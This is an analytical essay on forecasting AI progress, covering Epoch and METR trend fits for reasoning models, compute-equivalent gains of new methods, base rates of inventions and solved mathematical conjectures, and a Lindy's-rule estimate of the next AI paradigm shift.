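A public contest called the NanoGPT speedrun is a good example of a relay. Volunteers compete to train the same language model as fast as possible on standard hardware. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that they have cut the time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes, a 33-fold speed-up, in 82 recorded steps. The average step therefore made training only about 4% faster. Two of the most active contributors told METR in interviews that they spent most of their time on ideas that didn't work.

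### A step, a bend or a smooth curve

The Epoch study that found a jump and a steeper slope for reasoning models tested these possibilities. It found an acceleration in three measures: Epoch's own index, METR's time horizon and an index built from several maths benchmarks. Epoch AI fitted eight curves. One was a straight line, *y* = *a* + *bt*, where *t* is time in years, and another was a line with at most one bend. A third, the "reasoning split", gave reasoning models and other models separate lines. The other five were smooth curves that steepen over time. The most extreme was the hyperbola *y* = *a* + *b*/(*t*₀ − *t*), which becomes infinite at the date *t*₀.

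The researchers compared the curves by testing how well each one forecast later scores. They fitted each curve to the early scores, measured its error in predicting the scores of models from the next six months, added one more model to the data and repeated the process.

The reasoning split predicted best on those three measures, which favours the interruption view, at least for mathematics and programming. But some of the smooth curves, which assume no interruption, did nearly as well. Nobody could have sorted models into reasoning and non-reasoning before the first reasoning models existed, so the test helps with forecasting after a shift has begun, but not with forecasting the shift itself. The label "reasoning" is also a little loose, because developers started using more reinforcement learning and more compute for answering within the same few months.

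The 90% acceleration in April 2024 comes from an earlier analysis, in which Epoch AI looked for a bend in its index without using the label. It tested 5,000 possible dates for a change of slope, using the 17 models that had set a new top score between December 2021 and December 2025. The best fit was 8 April 2024, when the rate rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year. When the researchers resampled the data, a bent line did better than a straight one in 80% to 90% of the samples, depending on the criterion. The 90% range for the date ran from March 2023 to 19 August 2024, so it ended before OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September.

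Something else may have already sped up progress five months before o1-preview, or the method may have placed the break too early. The method required the two lines to meet, so it could detect a change in slope but not a sudden jump. Epoch AI's newer analysis, with data up to September 2026, did not require the lines to meet. On the day of o1-preview's release, the line for reasoning models is at 137.3 and the line for other models is at about 132.6, a jump of 4.7 points, or nearly nine months of progress at the old rate. If we extend the steeper line backwards, it meets the flatter one in early February 2024. An analysis that doesn't allow for jumps will therefore tend to place the change in slope months too early, even if nothing changed before o1-preview's release.

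The best score had already started rising before September, though. After a nearly flat year, it rose by 3.5 points between February and June 2024, when Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Epoch classes as a non-reasoning model. By February 2025 the best non-reasoning model, GPT-4.5, was eleven points above Claude 3 Opus. Both explanations are probably partly right. Reasoning models produced a jump in scores, and other models were also improving faster than they had in 2023.

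The step was hard to recognise at the time. Epoch's 90% range for a new non-reasoning model in September 2024 runs from about 127 to 138, and o1-mini, one of the two early versions of o1, was within it at 136.6. The full o1 exceeded the range in December, when it scored 142.7 against an upper limit of about 139. These ranges also use later data, so a forecaster in 2024 would have been even less sure.

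All of this also depends on the modelling assumptions that set the intervals between scores on the index. The forum post *General capability* compares the index to IQ, where going from 115 to 130 need not be the same increase in ability as going from 85 to 100. Different assumptions could turn a bend in the trend into a straight line. A sudden jump would remain under any rescaling that kept the models in the same order, but its size would change.

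### METR's doubling times

METR's series of time horizons goes back to GPT-2 in 2019 and is easier to interpret. Its main figure is the length of task that a model completes half the time. In January 2026 METR (2026) revised its set of tasks and published the time in which the horizon doubled, with the old tasks and the new ones:

| Models released | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
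|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | 196 days | 196 days |
| 2023 onwards | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 onwards | 109 days | 89 days |

Doubling every 196 days multiplies the horizon by about 3.6 in a year, while doubling every 89 days multiplies it by about 17. The top row includes the recent models, so it doesn't show the pre-2024 trend alone. METR did not retest the models from before 2023 and used their old estimates in both columns.

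Growth was faster after 2024 with either set of tasks, but the choice of tasks made a large difference. The revision lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend steeper. METR accepts that the trend is somewhat sensitive to the mix of tasks, and it gives no error range for the 89-day doubling time. It also timed people on only five of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the times for the rest. In March, METR (2026) reported that fixing a modelling mistake had lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. That would lengthen the doubling time by only a few days, because the horizon had doubled more than seven times since the start of 2024.

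The newest models are the hardest to measure, because they can do almost all of METR's tasks. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a range of 5 to 66 hours. He concludes that nobody can tell whether the apparent acceleration of early 2026 was real. A statistical re-analysis, *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted trends of different shapes to METR's results and found that the data could not distinguish between them.

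Another critic argues in *How to game the METR plot* that the smooth trend is almost built into the method. METR assumes that a model's chance of success falls along a fixed type of curve as tasks get longer, and it mostly adds models that it expects to set a record. As a result, a model that solves one more task than the last will nearly always seem to continue the line. This is a good reason not to treat the smoothness as evidence for the relay view. But it doesn't explain the change in slope, because the method doesn't determine how quickly developers produce a model that solves one more task.

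METR's older estimates for individual models show no clear jump when reasoning models arrived. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a horizon of 19 minutes in June 2024, and o1-preview had 22 minutes in September. An updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, still without built-in reasoning, reached 30 minutes in October, and the full o1 reached 39 minutes in December. The error ranges of all four overlap. The method that sharply raised OpenAI's AIME score therefore made little immediate difference to the length of software task a model could finish, and the gains came over the following year.

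Benchmarks may also exaggerate the acceleration in ordinary work. METR (2026) points out that its tasks are self-contained, while most projects that take people months require collaboration. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses OpenAI's data on how its own staff use AI. He finds that between June and October 2026, the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's models could finish 80% of the time grew far more slowly than it would have on METR's trend.

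### How much compute was the idea worth?

A developer can improve its models by finding a better method or buying more compute. The compute-equivalent gain of a new method is the factor by which training compute would have to grow to give the same improvement with the old method. If the gain is *f*, the new method needs only *C*/*f* compute to produce a model as good as the old method produces with compute *C*.

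Ho and Berg estimated this gain for reasoning training in a 2025 article for Epoch AI. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) report Ho and Berg's result as about tenfold and add that reasoning models cost much more to run. Ho and Berg call their estimates highly uncertain. Ideally, they would compare two models that differ only in reasoning training, but they were not sure that even Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet meet that condition. They also had little data, and some models may have seen the test questions in training. They still think the improvement was very large on some benchmarks.

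Whether a tenfold gain counts as a break in the trend depends on how fast progress already was. The compute behind notable models has grown about 4.1 times a year, according to the figures Gundlach and colleagues use. Ho and colleagues found in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that better methods made training about 2.8 times more efficient each year. Together, these rates amount to nearly twelve times more compute each year, so a tenfold gain equals about eleven months of ordinary progress. The step on Epoch's index equaled about nine months. Both estimates are rough and they come from different data, so their agreement may be partly luck, but they suggest that the immediate effect of reasoning training was equal to a little under a year of progress.

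The ordinary rate of improvement in methods is disputed. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates that the compute needed to match an existing level of ability falls by a factor of about 60 a year. A tenfold gain would be less than seven months of progress at that rate, but more than two years at Ho and colleagues' rate. Whether an idea that brings such a gain looks like a major break from the trend therefore depends on which estimate is used.

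Some researchers doubt that a single efficiency multiplier can describe a change of this kind. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists reinforcement learning on checkable problems among the changes that are "not really quantifiable as 'efficiency'". This seems right for the hardest tasks. There may be no realistic increase in pretraining that would have brought GPT-4o to o1's score on some of them, in which case the gain can't be meaningfully expressed as a multiplier. A single multiplier also leaves out the steeper trend that followed.

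### A few large ideas or many small ones?

Ho and colleagues estimated that methods for training language models became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out which ideas produced this gain. They took a small modern transformer, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same accuracy. Most changes reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All of them together, including the change to the transformer itself, reduced it by a factor of 7.9 at this small scale. This is less than the 21.7 obtained by multiplying the separate gains, because the effects of some improvements overlap.

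That left most of the 22,000 unexplained. The team then compared transformers with LSTMs, an older design for language models, at several sizes, and found that the transformer's advantage grew with compute. The advantage was about eightfold at an easy standard and 29-fold at a harder one. They extended the curves to estimate a 77-fold advantage at 2017 compute levels and a 352-fold advantage at 2023 levels.

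Another change also mattered more at large scale. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to spend most of any added compute on a larger network. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues used a model called Chinchilla to show that the amount of training text should grow as fast as the network. Gundlach and colleagues estimated the contribution of this change at a factor of 3.7 by 2023, and that of everything else they counted at a factor of 2.6.

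The three factors multiply to roughly 3,360. On a logarithmic scale, where a factor of 100 counts twice as much as a factor of 10, the transformer accounts for 72% of the total, the Chinchilla correction for 16% and all the other changes for 12%. Progress was therefore concentrated in very few ideas. Ho and colleagues' estimate of 22,000 is 6.5 times larger, and many small ideas could make up the difference. Even if they did, the transformer and the Chinchilla correction together would still account for about 72% of the 22,000 on the same scale.

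The result depends heavily on extrapolation. The largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million adjustable numbers, thousands of times fewer than the leading models of 2023. Researchers have also spent years learning to train large transformers and hardly any time on large LSTMs, so a well-tuned LSTM might do better than the curves indicate. When Gundlach and colleagues raised or lowered the difference between the curves by 25%, the two large changes still accounted for most of the gain. However, Ho and colleagues had earlier analyzed data from hundreds of published models for methods whose advantage grows with scale, and found a negligible effect. The newer evidence seems better on this point because it comes from controlled experiments, but it covers much smaller models.

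If Gundlach and colleagues are right, the history of language models doesn't fully support either view. A smooth rise in efficiency is weak evidence that ideas arrive smoothly, because one idea from 2017, the transformer, kept adding to measured efficiency for years. Its advantage grew with compute, and developers kept increasing compute. Today's best transformers would seem to become 63% more efficient every year if the baseline were the LSTM, even with no new ideas. They would show no yearly growth if the baseline were an ordinary transformer, because their advantage over it stays at about a factor of two.

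The speedrun is compatible with this. Its volunteers work on one small model, so they cannot benefit from an idea whose advantage appears only at large scale, and they started with a transformer. We should expect many small steps within a paradigm. Gundlach and colleagues found long periods of such steps between "rare architectural transitions".

The appendix to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) offers another explanation for why the ideas that mattered work best at large scale. Developers may have found these ideas because they were scaling up compute and looking for methods that suited it. If compute had stopped growing, they might have looked for and found a different kind of idea. The past concentration of important ideas among those that work best at scale would then partly reflect how much money developers had to spend.

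### Gradual or sudden?

Reasoning models plausibly improved gradually. OpenAI reportedly had an early version in November 2023, more than a year before the full o1. Developers usually test a new method on small models first and start very large training runs only occasionally, so the method tends to reach users as a series of improving versions. METR's horizons fit this pattern, rising from 22 minutes for o1-preview to 39 for o1 and about 90 for its successor o3 in April 2025. Epoch AI has also called reasoning models "continuous with prior innovations", but it was discussing how companies divide compute between developing models and serving users, so the remark is weak evidence about how fast abilities rise.

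Gradual improvement can still be fast. One year after o1-preview, Epoch's trend line for reasoning models stood at about 151, while the older trend line would have reached 139. That twelve-point difference is nearly two years of progress at the old rate. Less than five points came from the initial step and the rest from the steeper slope, so looking only for a sudden jump would miss most of the effect.

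Progress was this fast partly because reinforcement learning used little compute at first, so developers could increase it many times over without waiting for new data centres. Epoch AI estimates that o3's reinforcement learning took about 10% as much compute as its pretraining. Three months later, a slide in xAI's presentation of Grok 4 implied a figure of 100%. Once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pretraining, a developer can't increase it tenfold again without much more compute in total. This suggests that a new paradigm should bring a year or two of fast progress and then a slowdown. But in June 2026 Epoch's index was still rising in a straight line, at 14 points a year. Either reinforcement learning still had room to grow or other ideas had taken over from it, as one would expect on the relay view, and we can't tell which from the index alone.

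The next shift could be more abrupt. The argument that small tests give early warning assumes that good ideas look good in small tests. Gundlach and colleagues point out that some may look modest, or even harmful, until somebody tries them with a lot of compute. DeepSeek's small maths model of February 2024, which gained only five points from reinforcement learning, may be an example. With such an idea, a developer that had a lot of compute ready could go from an unimpressive experiment to a much stronger model in one training run. Reasoning models took longer than that, but their history doesn't rule it out.

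How sudden a change looks also depends on which models the observer can see. From August to October 2026, METR examined internal data at Anthropic. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR found the company improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Zvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who saw only the public models could have interpreted the same period as a single jump at Anthropic's Mythos model, with no change in the rate of improvement. That interpretation is untenable once the unreleased models are included.

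METR attributed about 80% of this acceleration to the company's use of AI in its own research, and was confident that faster compute growth was not the cause. Progress can therefore speed up without a new training paradigm. The evidence is hard to check because Anthropic removed most of the material that METR had found most useful. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later rate look faster by comparison.

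A forecast depends heavily on which years the trend line covers. METR's full series starts in 2019 and includes the arrival of reasoning models, so its 196-day doubling time already reflects at least one shift. A line fitted only to models since September 2024 covers no shift detectable in Epoch's index, but its steeper slope reflects the last one. Extending that line assumes either that reinforcement learning will keep producing gains or that new ideas will replace it in time. A forecaster who then adds a separate allowance for new ideas may count some of them twice.

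## Do discoveries in other fields arrive at a steady rate?

AI has had too few paradigm shifts for us to tell whether they come at a steady rate, but other fields have longer records. Economists have listed major inventions back to the eighteenth century, and the dates of famous mathematical problems go back further. People might have been able to estimate how often these discoveries would come, even though they couldn't have described most of them beforehand.

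Discoveries that arrive at a steady rate can still be unevenly spaced. A fire station may get three calls one night and none for the next two, even if the chance of a call never changes. A Poisson process describes such events, and the variance of its counts equals their average. If a field makes ten discoveries a decade on average, most decades should have between four and sixteen. Counts whose variance exceeds their average are called overdispersed, meaning that discoveries bunch together more than we would expect at a constant rate.

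### Major inventions

The economist Joseph Schumpeter linked long waves in the economy to clusters of basic innovations, meaning inventions important enough to start new industries. Silverberg and Verspagen (2003) tested whether such clusters exist in *Breaking the waves*. They built a new time series from earlier lists of innovations, defined clustering in several precise ways and tested each with Poisson regression, a method for modelling counts of events. The evidence supported only the weakest definition, overdispersion, which means that the counts varied more than a Poisson model predicts.

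A constant rate is therefore slightly wrong for these inventions, but a forecaster could still have used the long-run average with a wider range around it. If the variance is twice the average, a decade expected to bring ten inventions could plausibly bring anywhere from one to nineteen.

De Groot and Franses (2005) found more of a pattern. *Cycles in basic innovations* fitted a Poisson model with repeating cycles to yearly counts of basic innovations from 1764 to 1976, and the results suggest cycles of 5, 13, 24, 34 and 61 years. If these cycles were real, a forecaster could predict which decades would have many innovations. But the data cover only three and a half of the longest cycles, and a model with five cycles can fit a lot of random bunching. A successful forecast of innovations after 1976 would be much better evidence.

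All these tests rely on lists that people compiled afterwards. It can take decades to see that an invention has started a new industry, so a list may include fewer inventions from its final decades even if inventors were just as productive then.

### Chance and readiness

Newton and Leibniz independently developed calculus, and Darwin and Wallace independently arrived at natural selection. Multiple discoveries like these help show how much a discovery depends on one person's luck or talent. The sociologist Robert Merton, who collected 264 of them, thought discoveries depend very little on either. *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (2014) quotes his hypothesis that "singletons, rather than multiples, are the exception requiring distinctive explanation". Singletons are discoveries that only one person made, and Brooke explains in the London Review of Books that Merton thought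 they would have been multiples if somebody had not published first. He took scientists' concern for priority as evidence that they expect rivals to make the same discovery.

If Merton is right, the date of a discovery should depend more on whether the field is ready for it than on accidents. But his hypothesis, which he himself called "apparently incorrigible", is hard to test because a defender can always claim that somebody else would have made a given discovery later.

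The psychologist Dean Simonton collected 1,434 cases and used Poisson models to study how many people make the same discovery. Suppose that many researchers each have a small, independent chance of making a discovery, and that on average one of them succeeds. Under this model, 37% of such discoveries are missed, 37% are made by one person, 18% by two people and 8% by three or more. Luck alone can therefore produce many cases in which several people make the same discovery. In a 2004 book, Simonton treated chance as the primary cause of scientific creativity, with logic, genius and the spirit of the times helping or limiting it.

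More recent data count against the simple Poisson model. Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, tested it on Merton's cases, Simonton's cases, 880 cases from a database of protein structures and a new set. For the new set, they selected 12,564 highly cited papers that later researchers tended to cite without also citing the earlier work behind them. They treated papers that had displaced the same earlier work as versions of one discovery. In all four sets, discoveries with many discoverers were more common than they would be if the chances were independent.

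This grouping is rather loose. For example, Li and colleagues count Franklin and Gosling's 1953 paper on DNA as an independent proposal of Watson and Crick's double helix, although Watson and Crick had seen some of Franklin's data. Still, a long tail makes sense if some problems attract far more researchers than others. Li and colleagues think the long tail supports Merton's main claim that discoveries arise from their historical context, even though it contradicts the Poisson model.

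Lists of multiples can't show how common multiples are, because nobody lists all the other discoveries for comparison. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025) identifies 64 of 80 annotated papers as simultaneous discoveries, but only 34 of these were independent. In the other 30 cases, the same authors had spread their findings over several papers.

Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* looks for studies that measure independent discoveries as a share of a known total. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2% said that somebody had beaten them to the result of their current project, which implies that about 2.5% of projects are beaten before they finish. In the protein database, which covers nearly all work in its field, more than one team had independently worked on 2.9% of the proteins. The American patent office decided 1,329 disputes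 over who had invented something first, equal to 0.02% of the roughly 6.3 million patents.

If the chance that somebody else publishes an abandoned idea is 2–3% a year, the idea has a 54–67% chance of remaining unpublished after twenty years. Most of these ideas are minor, though, and Clancy thinks independent discovery is more common when people know that an idea will be important. Even then, independent discovery can take a long time. The mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on a problem for twenty years when the Cold War ended and he could ask a Soviet colleague about it. Soviet mathematicians had done a lot of work on such problems.

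The number of teams working on a problem can therefore matter more than the talent of any one team. A single team with a 5% chance of success each year would take twenty years on average. If ten teams each had that chance independently, there would be a 40% chance that at least one succeeded in a given year, and the average wait would fall to two and a half years. Reasoning models were closer to the ten-team case, since at least three groups besides OpenAI were working on related methods.

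Multiple discoveries can also show whether the chance of success changes over time. *Busses come in threes, why do proofs come in twos?* (2011) treats independent proofs of a theorem as Poisson events, on the assumption that researchers work in isolation. If proofs of a theorem came at a constant rate of one a century, the chance of a second within a year of the first would be 1%. If close pairs are much more common than that, the chance of a proof must rise before the first one appears, perhaps because somebody has published a tool that both mathematicians then use. A forecaster who used the average rate over the century would miss this rise.

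### How long famous problems stay open

Mathematical conjectures are especially useful for testing whether discoveries arrive at a steady rate. A conjecture is a precise claim that nobody has yet proved or disproved, so a forecaster can say exactly what would count as settling it without knowing what idea will do so. The dates when conjectures were posed and settled are also easier to establish than the dates of most inventions.

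In 2010, Arbesman and Courtland used the history of 18 solved problems to forecast when someone would solve an open one, P versus NP, which is the question of whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose answers they can quickly check. They estimated a roughly 50% chance that it would be settled by 2024. Critics objected that the sample included no unsolved problems. Leaving them out makes waits look too short, because the hardest problems are the most likely to still be open.

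Hisano and Sornette (2012), in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, found the dates of 144 conjectures listed on Wikipedia, of which 60 had been settled and 84 were still open. In the simplest model that fitted the data, mathematicians have a 1% chance of settling any given open conjecture each year, whatever its age. Under this model, the average wait is 100 years, and half of all conjectures are settled within about 69 years.

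Three other kinds of curve fitted nearly as well, so the data can't show that the chance stays the same as a conjecture gets older. This matters for AI because the Astral Codex Ten estimate, which gives an even chance of waiting another nine years after the first nine, assumes that a longer wait so far means a longer wait to come. If the rate were constant, the time already spent waiting would not affect the expected remaining wait.

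Hisano and Sornette put the chance of a solution to P versus NP by 2024 at 41%, but that seems to be the chance measured from 1971, when computer scientists posed the problem. At a rate of 1% a year, a new problem has a 41% chance of being solved within 53 years. By 2012, however, P versus NP had already gone unsolved for 41 of those years. The chance of a solution in the remaining twelve was only about 11%, or slightly more if a growing number of mathematicians raised the rate. Nobody had solved it by the end of 2024, which we should expect if the chance was 11%, though it would not be very surprising at 41% either.

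Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* uses a longer-running list of conjectures from AI Impacts, a research group that studies past technologies for clues about AI. She and her colleagues collected the conjectures from Wikipedia in 2014 and updated their status in 2020. They estimated how long conjectures stay open using a method from medical statistics that includes conjectures that are still open. For example, one posed in 1980 and still open in 2020 counts as having lasted at least forty years. Their curve has a half-life of 117 years, which means an open conjecture has about a 0.6% chance of being resolved each year.

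The two estimates differ by less than a factor of two, but both lists come from Wikipedia, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Mathematicians remember conjectures that stayed open for a long time and tend to forget those settled in a few years, which makes waits look longer. Bergal points out that people may also be more likely to remember an old conjecture if somebody eventually solved it, which would make waits look shorter. Nobody knows how far these two biases cancel out.

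Even a correct rate gives a much less precise forecast for one conjecture than for a group. At 1% a year, mathematicians should settle about eight of the 84 open conjectures in a decade, and any number from three to thirteen would be unsurprising. A single conjecture has a 25% chance of being settled within 29 years and a 25% chance of still being open after 139. Anyone can test the group forecast after ten years, as Rosenberg's standard requires, but the outcome for P versus NP alone would be little evidence of whether the rate was right.

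The number of solutions per year can also grow even if each problem's chance of being solved stays steady. On the curve that Hisano and Sornette fitted, it doubled about every twenty years between 1850 and 2000. They link the growing number of conjectures to the growing number of mathematicians. A forecaster who counts AI ideas per year since the 1950s can't assume a steady number either, because far more people now work on AI.

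Kang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Scientific and technological knowledge grows linearly over time*, argue instead that knowledge as a whole grows steadily. Their supporting data include a list of conjectures proved since 1960, and the first four were proved 60, 78, 8 and 24 years after they were posed. Even if total knowledge grows steadily, such uneven delays would make it very hard to predict when the next proof will come.

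AI may soon make the old rates for conjectures obsolete. Fortune (2026) reports that in July an AI model resolved a problem that mathematicians had been trying to solve since 1939. One such case is weak evidence of a change, because we should expect nearly one solution a year from 84 open conjectures anyway. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes a February challenge in which AI models had a week to solve ten research-level questions and succeeded on more than half. These questions were not famous conjectures, so the old rate doesn't apply to them. But if AI systems began to settle several listed conjectures a year, forecasts based on the historical rate would be much too low, and no one could have foreseen this from the data up to 2012.

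### Sudden jumps in technology

Counts of inventions and proofs measure how often ideas arrive, but a developer preparing safeguards also needs to know how often ideas produce large jumps in performance. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) covers 38 trends, such as the speed of crossing the Atlantic and the height of the tallest building. The researchers extended each trend and measured how many years early each new record came. For example, if a record had been rising by two units a year and then rose by 200 units in five years, that would count as a jump of 95 years.

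They found 63 events that produced 88 jumps of more than ten years. Ten of these events, including the first nuclear weapons and the first telegraph cable across the Atlantic, produced a jump of at least a hundred years that also stood out clearly from the earlier trend. On average, each trend had one of these large, clear jumps about every thousand years.

A forecaster can't use this figure as a base rate for technology in general, because the researchers chose trends they expected to contain jumps. Discover magazine reported that they offered between $50 and $500 for good examples. They describe their results as a loose upper bound for similar trends. But they may have missed jumps in the trends they studied, because they did not always examine a trend's whole history.

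The count also grew as AI Impacts searched. Its earlier page, *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, called jumps of more than ten years rare and said the group had verified about five. By 2020 the group had found 63 events, though only fifteen were clear departures from the trend. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, explains that the group had found jumps where it wasn't looking for them, and that more systematic methods had picked up cases that don't look remarkable to the eye.

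The number of jumps depends on the growth curve the researchers expected. If they assumed linear or exponential growth, the size of the Royal Navy's largest ships jumped eleven times on one measure and six on another. If they assumed a curve that accelerates more steeply, neither measure had a jump of more than ten years' progress. AI forecasters have the same problem, because smooth curves fit Epoch's index nearly as well as a sudden break does.

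Researchers also have to decide what counts as one event. In 1986 and 1987, physicists found three superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance, and each raised the record temperature by at least ten years' worth of progress. All three belonged to the same new family, the cuprates, so they are a cluster of three discoveries if each material is counted but only one if the family is. Splitting ideas can create clusters, and combining them can hide real ones. Anyone listing AI advances makes a similar choice when they count reasoning models as one idea instead of counting verifiers, STaR and reinforcement learning separately.

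Some kinds of trend jump much more often than others. Grace reports an average of 4.6 jumps for the 16 trends that track a single feature of a product, such as a ship's size, but only 0.7 for the other 22. The study's two AI trends, in chess and image recognition, had no jump of more than ten years. o1 would not have counted as such a jump either, because it was less than two years ahead of the earlier trend on Epoch's index. The study is therefore little help in estimating how often to expect another jump of o1's size.

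It may be more useful for predicting what follows a jump. Of the 15 trends whose growth rate changed sharply, 14 had at least one of those changes at the same time as a jump. Reasoning models fit this pattern, since Epoch's index rose faster after the initial jump. Grace calls the link a quick observation that somebody should check before relying on it.

Some jumps were also predictable from other trends. A ballistic missile is unpowered for most of its flight, so to cross the Atlantic it must start out far faster than the planes of the 1950s. Someone tracking the rising speed of rockets could have forecast that the record speed for delivering weapons across the ocean would jump once rockets had the range. Reinforcement learning on chains of reasoning had a similar threshold, because it works only on a model that already succeeds occasionally. A forecaster who knew the method could in principle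 have improved on a base rate by tracking how often models succeeded, but could not have done this for a method nobody had described.

### When one new thing leads to another

A Poisson process assumes that one discovery doesn't affect the chance of the next, but ideas often build on each other. *The dynamics of correlated novelties* (Tria, Loreto and colleagues, 2013) studied this with records of everyday activity: words in books, songs on a music site, edits to Wikipedia and tags on web pages. It counted anything that appeared for the first time as a novelty, such as a new word in a text or an artist that a listener had not heard before.

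The number of novelties grew roughly as *N* to the power β, where *N* is the number of events so far and β is between 0.45 and 0.78. Because β is below one, novelties became rarer as events accumulated. Doubling the number of novelties took between 2.4 and 4.7 times as many events. *Dynamics on expanding spaces (2017)* reviews older models in which novelties appear at a constant rate, and these would not fit such data.

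Tria and colleagues also compared the real order of events with a random shuffle. Related events came closer together in the real order, as they would if hearing one song by an artist led someone to try others. To explain both findings, they imagined an urn of coloured balls. At each step, somebody draws a ball, puts it back and adds ρ more of the same colour. If that colour has never come up before, they also add ν + 1 balls of new colours. When ν is smaller than ρ, the number of different colours drawn grows roughly as the number of draws to the power ν/ρ. When ν is larger than ρ, the number of different colours grows in proportion to the number of draws, so new colours keep appearing at a steady rate.

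This model partly answers Deutsch's objection that discoveries change the process that produces them. Every new colour changes what the urn contains and nobody can list the colours in advance, yet their total number follows a simple law. But the law holds only while ρ and ν stay the same on average, and nobody has shown that anything similar is true of research. Hearing a song for the first time is also much easier than finding a new way to train an AI system.

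The model measures time in draws, not years. If β were 0.5, a field would have to do four times as much total work to double its total number of new ideas. It could still produce a steady number each year, but only by doing more work each year than the last. A forecaster who expected that steady number to continue would also be assuming that the work would keep growing.

If discoveries cluster because one new idea makes others more likely, the chance of another is highest soon after the last and falls during a quiet period. A forecaster using the long-run average would underestimate the chance of another shift just after one and overestimate it after a long wait, even if she correctly predicted the total over several decades.

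## How is a base rate of AI paradigm shifts calculated?

To calculate a base rate for AI, a forecaster needs a list of past shifts with dates. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, gives one in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*. He dates the first advance only to the 1950s, and taking it as 1950 gives these gaps:

| Advance | Year | Years since the previous one |
|---|---|---|
| Neural networks | 1950 | – |
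| Multilayer perceptron | 1967 | 17 |
| Deep learning | 2010 | 43 |
| Transformer | 2017 | 7 |
| Training on human feedback | 2022 | 5 |
| Chain-of-thought reasoning | 2024 | 2 |

A multilayer perceptron is a neural network with at least one layer between its input and its output, and deep learning is the training of networks with many such layers. In training on human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and the model learns to give the kind they prefer. Developers used this method to turn language models into chatbots.

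Alexander is answering people who say that language models can never become AGI, so AGI needs a new paradigm and is too far off to worry about. He accepts the need for a new paradigm for the sake of argument and asks how new it would have to be. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, thinks the first AGI may still use deep learning but not language models. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, thinks it will combine deep learning with something else. So the missing advance might be as large as the transformer, or as large as deep learning itself.

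### Lindy's rule

Alexander estimates an even chance that an equally large advance will succeed the transformer within nine years. This estimate comes from Lindy's rule, under which anything that has lasted for some time has an even chance of lasting as long again, and the transformer has lasted nine years. By the same rule, the median wait for a successor to deep learning, which has lasted sixteen years, is another sixteen.

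The rule also gives the other probabilities. Suppose a forecaster assumes that she is looking at the transformer's reign at a random moment, so that the nine years so far are equally likely to be any fraction of the total. There is then a 75% chance that they are less than three-quarters of it. If they are, the whole reign is longer than twelve years and more than three years remain. The chance of a successor within three years is therefore 25%. In general, a paradigm that has lasted *a* years will last at least *t* more with probability

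*a*/(*a* + *t*).

Deep learning has a 25% chance of ending within a little over five years. Alexander warns against halving the median to find such figures, because the distribution has a long tail. The transformer, for example, has a 25% chance of lasting another 27 years and a 10% chance of lasting another 81.

Alexander concludes that even someone who thinks AGI needs another advance of this size should give AGI a 25% chance of arriving within three to five years. He adds that people who expect AGI from language models alone think it will take about as long. But his estimate assumes that the next large advance will be the one AGI needs. If only half of such advances would lead to AGI, the 25% falls to about 12%. This assumption matters less for capability thresholds, since a large advance of any kind could move a model past one.

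He also expects little delay between finding a new paradigm and using it fully. Developers took five years to get from the transformer to ChatGPT, but they spent most of that time building up compute, which they now have.

His last argument is that large developers won't risk much on new paradigms while scaling up language models still works. If it stops working, he expects them to try the proposals they already have, and progress to resume after a few months. On this view, the date of the next shift depends on when the present method stops working, not on how long ago the last shift happened. Lindy's rule would then be the wrong way to estimate it, though Alexander's advice to extrapolate from current progress could still be right.

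### The same answer from a Poisson process

Lindy's rule can hold even if paradigms don't get harder to replace as they age. Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, shows that the effect also arises when the chance of an ending is the same every year but unknown. A forecaster who knew that transformer-sized advances had a constant 5% chance of arriving each year would not change her forecast after nine years without one. If she didn't know the rate, those nine years would be evidence that it is low.

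The calculation takes two steps. In a Poisson process with λ events a year on average, the chance of no event in *t* years is e^(−λ*t*). Suppose the forecaster begins by treating every value of λ as equally plausible, which statisticians call a uniform prior. After *a* years without an event, she gives each value a weight of e^(−λ*a*), so high rates lose most of their weight. Averaging the chance of *t* more quiet years over these weights gives

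∫ e^(−λ(*a* + *t*)) dλ ÷ ∫ e^(−λ*a*) dλ = *a*/(*a* + *t*),

where both integrals run from zero to infinity. This is Lindy's rule again.

Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, reach the same formula for an event that hasn't happened yet. They start from a prior proportional to 1/λ, so the answer doesn't depend on whether time is measured in days or years. That prior gives no usable forecast when no events have been observed, so they add one imaginary event. They warn that this makes low rates artificially unlikely. The formula therefore gives poor forecasts when the record is still short and there are good reasons to expect a long wait.

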